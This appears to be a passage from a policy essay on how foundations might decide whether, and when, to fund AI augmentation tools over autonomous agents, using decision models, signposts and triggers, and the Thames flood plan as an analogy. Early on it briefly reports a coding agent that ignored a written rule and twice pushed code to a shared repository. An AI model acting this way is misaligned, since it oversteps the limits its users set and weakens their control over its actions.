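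Other signs of demand are ambiguous. Companies might be registering more agents with Microsoft's Agent 365 because they are using more, or because the incidents made them want a list of the ones they already had. The day before it published Nolan's article, Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million workers access to ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon may have decided to do this before July, and access to a chatbot doesn't determine who directs the work.

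Individual users may respond to a bad experience by adding controls. In the Tech Trenches article, a developer who runs coding agents every day reports that one of them ignored a written rule and twice sent code to a shared repository. The developer concluded that such rules need software to enforce them, and still uses agents.

Insurance and purchasing contracts could reveal changes in demand more clearly, because their prices can depend on who directs the work. Suppose an insurer charges a law firm an extra $50,000 a year to cover agents that run unattended. If the firm produces 1,000 briefs a year, this adds $50 to the cost of each and removes half of the agent's $100 advantage per brief. Requiring a lawyer to approve each brief would be a safeguard, but the insurer would create demand for augmentation tools if it gave a discount only when the lawyer had chosen the arguments.

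Such terms take time to appear. An annual policy that began in June 2026 would not renew until June 2027, and public contracts often last several years. A researcher could collect 100 insurance policies and invitations to bid from before the incidents and compare them with their replacements. Having two people independently code all 200 documents would cost about $160,000, if each person spent four hours per document at $100 an hour.

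| Test | Length of developers' pauses | Contract terms that favour work people direct |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | No, since tools need new models too | Yes, if the terms distinguish directing from approving |
| Cost of reversal? | Unknown | Unknown, but premiums put a price on unattended work |
| Leads or lags? | Follows an incident within weeks, but says little about later products | Lags an incident by a year or more, but may lead changes in products |
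| Separates open from closed? | Hardly at all | Somewhat, since buyers who are free to leave may still prefer agents |
| Does the source gain? | Yes, since companies describe their own pauses | Little, if a neutral researcher reads the contracts |

### Four explanations and their predictions for 2027

Developers may have continued with agents because this way of working with AI has become too hard to change. If so, another incident in 2027 would probably lead to complaints and new controls, but few developers or customers would abandon agents. Customers who say they want more control would probably stay because of what they would lose by leaving.

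If agents are simply more useful, customers who suspended them after the incidents will probably bring them back once developers have fixed the problems, and new firms with nothing to replace will probably choose them too. Blind comparisons of finished work should also favour agents after accounting for errors.

Competition could also explain what happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone soon loses its lead. This explanation predicts that pauses will stay short in 2027 unless a law or an agreement makes every developer slow down, and that the leading company will be the most willing to wait. Anthropic's six-week pause fits the second prediction, though one case isn't much evidence.

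But competition explains the short pauses better than it explains the unchanged designs. OpenAI could have built lawyers a better editor for working with a model without delaying a single training run. If Congress imposed a waiting period and products still didn't change, rivalry over speed would not have been the main obstacle. Amodei says competition can also encourage responsible practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says customers sometimes have a similar influence. A large buyer would put this kind of pressure on developers if it changed suppliers to get more control over the work and said so publicly.

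The last possibility is that too little time has passed. If so, new designs should appear in the second half of 2027, after earlier signs such as orders for collaborative training tasks and revised insurance policies. If none of these appeared by the end of 2027, about 17 months after the first incidents, lack of time would no longer be a good explanation.

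## From indicators to a funding decision

By the end of 2027 it should be clearer whether the agent incidents led to new designs, but foundations have to set their budgets before then. A foundation that could spend $5 million on augmentation tools for legal work, for example, would have to use seven imperfect indicators to estimate whether the dominant way of working with AI can still be changed, and then decide whether to spend the money now or wait for better evidence.

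### The seven signs side by side

The table shows how the most quoted figure for each sign does on the five tests from lock-in research. The last column gives a measure that would do better.

| Sign and usual figure | Specific to agents? | Cost of reversal? | Leads or lags? | Separates open from closed? | Does the source gain? | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: total capital spending | No | Small unless all owners switch | Leads | Hardly | Yes | Spending on agent-only systems |
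| RL environments: total spending | Partly | Moderate | Leads | Poorly | Often | Share of new tasks that leave decisions to the user |
| Developer tools: agent users per completion user | Partly | Unknown | Lags | Poorly | Yes | Extra payment developers want on old projects |
| Workflows: large companies scaling agents | Yes | Unknown | Lags | Poorly | Somewhat | Capability lost, from a week without agents |
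| Law: number of official texts about agents | Yes | Low for guidance, higher for statutes | Lags | Hardly | Little | Binding rules that only an agent could meet |
| New entrants: money raised | Partly | Gives a rough price of entry | Leads | Weakly | Yes | Users who keep working with a collaborative product |
| Incidents: length of developers' pauses | No | Unknown | Quick, but says little about later products | Hardly | Yes | Contract terms that favour work people direct |

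None of the usual figures is both early and fully specific to agents. Spending plans and funding rounds come early, but much of the money goes to things that augmentation tools would also need. The company surveys and the counts of official texts cover only agents, but they lag.

Hardly anyone publishes the better measures, so a funder would have to pay for them. By the earlier estimates, two rounds of the developer trial would cost $1 million, two rounds of tests at ten companies $800,000, and coding the laws and contracts $200,000. The total is $2 million before the organisers' own costs. That is 4% of a $50 million budget but 40% of a $5 million one, so small foundations would do better to share the cost.

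### One fact counted four times

To combine several signs, a funder starts with the odds that the window is closed and multiplies them by each sign's likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × ratio of sign 1 × ratio of sign 2 × …

Suppose a funder starts with even odds that the window is closed, then sees four signs that are each twice as likely if it is closed as if it is open. If the signs are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the window is closed. If all four reflect the same fact, the funder should count it only once, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

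The mistake could reverse the decision. Suppose the $5 million programme would bring $20 million of benefits if the window is open and none if it is closed. With a 67% chance that the window is closed, the expected benefit is about $6.7 million and the programme is worth funding. With a 94% chance, the expected benefit falls to $1.2 million, which is too little to justify the cost.

Two signs are independent in this sense if, once you know whether the window is open, one doesn't help you predict the other. Most of the usual figures aren't independent, because they all depend on how popular agents are. When companies buy more agents, the share in McKinsey's survey goes up, cloud providers order more hardware, developers buy more training tasks and governments write more guidance. All of that could happen while customers were still free to leave.

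A funder can correct for this by asking how much each new sign adds to what it already knows. Suppose one sign has a ratio of 2, and each of the other three has a ratio of only 1.2 given the signs already counted. The odds become 2 × 1.2³, or about 3.5 to 1, which makes the chance of a closed window 78%. The programme breaks even at 75%, so the funding decision depends on the funder's guess about how much the signs overlap.

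The usual figures justify only a small change in a funder's estimate. The likelihood ratios suggested so far are about 1.1 for data-centre spending, 1.1 for the lack of new designs after the incidents, and 1 for both adoption and the number of official texts. Even if these indicators are independent, multiplying their ratios raises a funder's probability that it is too late from 50% to only about 55%.

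The better measures overlap less, since they cover things as different as unread code and the wording of insurance policies, but they still overlap. For example, both the developer trial and the company tests will show if people are losing the skills to work without agents.

### Fund now or wait

Let p be the chance that the window is open today, and h the chance that an open window closes during the wait. The programme costs c and has an expected benefit of B if it starts while the window is open. Funding it now is therefore worth pB − c.

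Suppose that waiting brings perfect evidence. The foundation will then spend the money only if the window has stayed open, which has a probability of p(1 − h), so waiting is worth p(1 − h)(B − c). Comparing the two, waiting is better when

c(1 − p(1 − h)) > phB.

The left side is the money the foundation can expect to save by not funding a programme that would fail. The right side is the benefit it can expect to lose because the window closes while it waits.

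With p = 0.5, c = $5 million and B = $20 million, funding now is worth $5 million. The value of waiting depends on h:

| Chance that an open window closes during the wait | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7.5 million |
| 20% | $6 million |
| 33% | $5 million |
| 50% | $3.75 million |

Waiting is justified only if h, the chance that an open window closes during the wait, is below one third. If the window had a 20% chance of closing each year, waiting one year would be justified but waiting two would not, because the chance over two years is 36%.

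Three of the four inputs are guesses. Only c can be based on market prices, such as the $23 million price of the set of training tasks. B requires someone to put a value on lawyers directing their own work, and p rests on a judgement that the signs have barely moved. The least certain input is h, because nobody has measured how quickly it is becoming harder to stop using agents. Repeating the developer trial would be a first step towards measuring this.

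The turning point is also sensitive to p. If the foundation thinks there is an 80% chance that the window is open, it has little to learn by waiting, so it should wait only if h is below about 8%. If it thinks the chance is 30%, it should wait unless h is above 78%.

Evidence is never perfect, which greatly weakens the case for waiting. Suppose the evidence gives the right answer four times in five, whether the window is open or closed. Even with no risk of the window closing, waiting is then worth $5.5 million, only $500,000 more than funding at once. The turning point drops from 33% to about 8%. If the foundation also had to pay $500,000 for a round of the developer trial, waiting would have no advantage.

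A small grant now could also make waiting more valuable. Suppose h is 40%, so that with perfect evidence waiting is worth $4.5 million and funding now is slightly better. If the foundation could halve h by spending $500,000 on recordings of lawyers working with today's tools, waiting would be worth $6 million, or $5.5 million after paying for the recordings, which is more than either original choice. Nobody knows whether recordings would have such a large effect, but it makes sense to look for cheap grants that keep later ones possible.

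### Signposts and triggers

Planners in other fields have developed methods for acting now while preparing to change course. RAND, an American research institute, devised one for the US Army, described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993). Planners take an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force major changes to it. They then look for events that could plausibly break each assumption within the planning period.

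A foundation that plans to pay for collaborative training tasks is assuming that a leading developer will train a model on them, and this could easily turn out to be false. A *signpost* is an event or threshold that clearly shows such an assumption getting weaker or stronger. Here it might be a developer signing an agreement to run a trial. The foundation can also take *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, such as paying for the developer's computing. *Hedging actions* prepare for its failure, for example by making sure that the tasks also work with an openly available model.

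The dangerous assumptions are often ones nobody has written down. In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar recalls a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this called an assumption, and the market declined before the company had fully considered a downturn. A funder of legal tools might likewise be assuming that lawyers want to keep choosing their own arguments.

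Dewar and colleagues looked for changes that the Army might have missed by asking 16 people at RAND to imagine that they had heard no news for 30 years. The participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions before judging whether the Army's way of operating still suited the world. The questions they chose showed which changes they thought mattered. A foundation could run the same exercise with lawyers, programmers and AI developers. They would imagine that they had heard nothing about AI until 2029, then choose what to ask before spending $5 million on augmentation tools.

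Good signposts are hard to find. The Army planners wanted to know what would show that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention wouldn't be enough, and even interventions in three of the next four conflicts would leave room for doubt. The RAND team's answer was to keep a tally of events on both sides and use judgement. A funder should treat news of companies abandoning agents the same way, and also record the companies that return to them.

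Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, add a map of alternative routes, which they compare to a metro map. Each line is an action and ends at a tipping point, where the action no longer meets the plan's objectives and the planner has to switch to another line. They call the date when an action reaches its tipping point its sell-by date. This date differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right.

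In their method, a *trigger* is a value of a signpost beyond which the planner carries out an action chosen beforehand. A funder can set a trigger by committing in advance to change course when an indicator reaches a certain value. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. If a foundation needs six months to approve a grant, and wants the money to reach law firms before they renew their software contracts in January 2028, it needs the evidence by July 2027.

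In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans propose judging trigger values by the outcomes they lead to. The foundation will change course unnecessarily if it sets a trigger too low, and act too late if it sets it too high.

### Moving the dates on the Thames

Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method on the Rhine delta, but simplified the problem so much that they call the result illustrative. London's flood defences are a real case of the same kind of planning. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its plan for the Thames estuary in 2012, the year before Haasnoot and colleagues' paper. The plan covers the rest of the century and includes several possible routes, with a procedure for switching between them.

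The Environment Agency follows ten indicators, from sea level to public attitudes, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). One of its limits is an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year. More frequent closures would raise maintenance costs, leave less time for repairs and disrupt shipping. The agency forecasts high tides to estimate when closures will reach the limit, and so when the walls upstream must be higher. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

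The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several dates that the agency changed after its ten-year review. The agency brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. It must now decide by 2040 instead of 2050 whether to upgrade the barrier or choose an alternative. The chosen option still has to be working by 2070, so the change allows ten more years for planning, approval and construction. In 2012 the agency had preferred two of the options, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, and the agency kept them all open.

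It changed the date by which the walls need to reach their required height, but not the height itself. A funder could similarly keep its thresholds fixed and move its deadlines as evidence comes in. Otherwise the funder will be tempted to raise a threshold whenever the evidence gets close to it.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. That would be far too slow for AI. Cursor's users went from mostly using it to complete lines of code to mostly delegating tasks to it in less than a year. A funder's figures are also easier to distort than tide levels, because companies have a commercial interest in how AI is used, and publishing a forecast of that use could change it.

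### Five triggers for 2027

The table gives five triggers that a foundation could adopt. The thresholds are proposals, because no earlier data exist to set them by.

| Indicator | Data source | Threshold | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payment developers want on old projects | Neutral trial with 200 developers in March and again in September | Average rises by at least $1,000 | 31 October | Move half the budget for new coding tools to tools that help people understand code written by agents |
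| Capability lost, from a week without agents | Tests at ten companies in April and again in October | Loss per case grows by at least a quarter at six of them | 30 November | Stop paying companies to switch mid-contract, and fund new firms and switches at renewal |
| Developers willing to train on collaborative tasks | Signed agreements | At least one leading developer | 30 June | If met, order the first 1,000 tasks; if not, fund a trial on an open model only |
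| People who keep using a collaborative product for work | Company records that an outsider has checked | A million weekly users, with half of new users active after six months | 31 December | If met, stop funding prototypes and pay for independent tests; if not, change nothing |
| Binding rules that only an agent could meet | Two researchers reading new American, European and Chinese laws | One such rule | End of each quarter | Stop new grants for tools that do the same task where the rule applies |

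A threshold has to be larger than the changes chance alone would produce. Suppose the extra payments developers want vary with a standard deviation of $4,000. The average for 200 developers has a standard error of about $280, and the difference between the averages of two separate groups of 200 has a standard error of $400. A rise of $1,000 is 2.5 times that, and chance alone would produce a rise that large less than once in a hundred trials. With only 20 developers in each round, chance would produce a $1,000 rise about one time in five.

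The target for collaborative products leads to action only if it is met, because missing it would be weak evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues call this response to good news a capitalising action, meaning one that takes advantage of an opportunity. A corrective action, by contrast, adjusts a plan that is going wrong.

They also allow for a complete reassessment when the assumptions critical to a plan are clearly no longer valid. The foundation could require one if the triggers for companies and for new laws were both reached. Reaching the triggers for both developers and companies would be a weaker reason, since a general loss of skills could set off both.

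The board should approve the table before the first results arrive and give a copy to someone outside the foundation. Otherwise, staff who like a programme will find reasons why a result doesn't count.

### What foundations spend now

The largest relevant philanthropic effort is probably Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that has committed $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Its members include the Ford, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and Omidyar Network (The NonProfit Times, *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity*). The money has to cover the arts, democracy, education and security as well as labour, so only part of it will go towards how people work with AI.

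The coalition announced its first pooled grants in May. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million for the first group of organisations and $10 million for an open call. Several of the grants are for $500,000. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists one to train journalists who report on AI, one for guidance to colleges and one to hold technology companies to account. These may be good causes, but none of the three grants pays for building or testing an augmentation tool.

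| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| One of Humanity AI's smaller grants | $500,000 |
| One round of the developer trial | $500,000 |
| Set of 5,000 collaborative training tasks | $23 million |
| Humanity AI, average per year | $100 million |
| Anthropic's possible yearly spending on RL environments, as discussed in 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| US government spending on AI research and development, per year, 2022–2024 | Nearly $3 billion |

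Humanity AI's five-year funding total is close to what Humans& raised in one round. The coalition could still pay for all the measurements described above with 2% of one year's funding, and for the training tasks with less than a quarter of it. It is unclear whether the coalition could change how most people work with AI, because nobody knows what that would cost.

The government figure comes from Acemoglu and colleagues, who think it is enough to make a difference. Their advice on grant-making is mainly for federal agencies. They want research on how to design AI that works with people to improve their decisions and help them learn. They consider this urgent because some combinations of a person and an AI system have done better than either would alone, while others have done worse.

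This is also a reasonable priority for a foundation. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without being right about everything. A small grant could therefore produce a useful tool before the tool is reliable. But the mixed results mean that keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee better work, so each grant for a tool should include money for a trial comparing the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

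Their choice of sectors could also help a foundation make its money go further. They recommend starting with health care and education, where governments pay much of the bill, including 92% of spending on American schools. They suggest, for example, that public health insurance could pay for care by nurse practitioners supported by AI tools. A foundation could fund a trial of such a tool and leave the much larger cost of buying it to the insurance programmes. This would work only if officials had agreed beforehand what result would persuade them to pay.

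The three economists prefer competitive prizes to detailed contracts, so that officials don't have to pick the winning design. With a prize, a foundation pays only if someone succeeds. This doesn't avoid the problem of waiting, because the prize has to compensate competitors for the risk of losing. A company with a 50% chance of winning would want a prize of about $10 million before spending $5 million of its own, so on average the foundation pays about as much as it would by funding the work directly. A prize saves money if competitors know better than the foundation what will work, or if they also expect to earn money from selling the product.

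Prizes also produce many losers. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics could tolerate large numbers of publicly funded firms failing, as they do in China. A foundation may be a better sponsor than the government because it doesn't answer to voters.

### When a verdict makes itself true

If foundations decide that it is too late to change how people work with AI, they will stop paying for augmentation tools, and the lack of tools may then make it too late. Suppose that changing how lawyers work would cost $40 million and two foundations have $25 million each, so they can pay for it only together. If each expects the other to give up, both will, and later observers will conclude that it was already too late when they did.

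Before acting on a verdict of "closed", a foundation should therefore ask what other funders plan to do. It should also state the verdict narrowly. "Closed to us, for legal briefs, at $5 million" does not rule out efforts by a larger funder or in another profession, whereas "agents have won" discourages everyone from trying.

Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar complaint about predictions of AGI. People can use its expected arrival to argue against almost any long-term investment outside AGI, including investment in workers' own skills. The economists can't rule out that AGI is close, but they think it foolish to treat this as certain and would rather invest for several possible futures.

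The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because organisations that depend on grants for augmentation tools gain from a verdict of "open", as do the foundation's own programme staff. Fixed triggers protect against both kinds of wishful thinking, provided that at least one of them leads to spending less.

### Evidence from interested parties

Most of the figures usually cited come from companies with something to sell. Dewar and colleagues advise choosing signposts that are hard to misrepresent, but admit that this isn't always possible. When it isn't, a funder can estimate how much the source's commercial interest weakens the evidence.

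Suppose the probability that customers in some industry can't leave their AI agents is 0.8 if the window for change is closed and 0.2 if it is open. Learning from a neutral researcher that they can't leave would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the only source is a vendor that always says customers can't leave when this is true, and says so half the time when it is false. The vendor's announcement has a probability of 0.9 if the window is closed (0.8 plus half of 0.2) and 0.6 if it is open (0.2 plus half of 0.8), so the ratio falls to 1.5. A funder who started at even odds should move to a 60% probability that the window is closed, instead of 80%.

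Silence from the same vendor would be more informative. It has a probability of 0.1 if the window is closed and 0.4 if it is open, so it would lower the funder's estimate that the window is closed to 20%. A list of figures that companies have stopped publishing is therefore worth keeping. A company may have an innocent reason for stopping, such as a change of product, so the funder should ask.

### Paying for a niche

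A foundation may want to fund augmentation tools even if it can't change the dominant way of working. Suppose a tool cost $5 million and only 2,000 lawyers ever used it, but it was worth $600 a year to each of them for five years. The benefit would be $6 million, more than the cost, even if every other lawyer used an agent.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe a niche product in China that succeeded without having to displace anything. Delivery workers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, which puts workers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. These workers used to get more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns the customer's speech into text and the worker's text into speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the workers with hearing impairments went on to outperform their colleagues.

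A niche can also be worth something even if its benefits don't cover its cost. Suppose the foundation's programme would bring $4 million of benefits, rather than nothing, if the window were already closed. Funding it now would then be worth $7 million at even odds (half of $20 million plus half of $4 million, minus the cost). Waiting for perfect evidence would be worth at most $7.5 million, and would be better only if the chance of the window closing during the wait were below about 7%. The more a programme would achieve as a niche, the less the foundation needs to know about the window before funding it.

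The foundation could use this argument to excuse almost any grant, so it should say in advance which benefit it is paying for. It should judge a niche tool by whether its users do better work and keep using it, and should not count a small group of satisfied lawyers as progress towards changing the profession. The tool might still matter to the profession later. If a vendor withdrew a popular agent or a court restricted its use, firms could switch more quickly to an existing tool that some lawyers already knew how to use.
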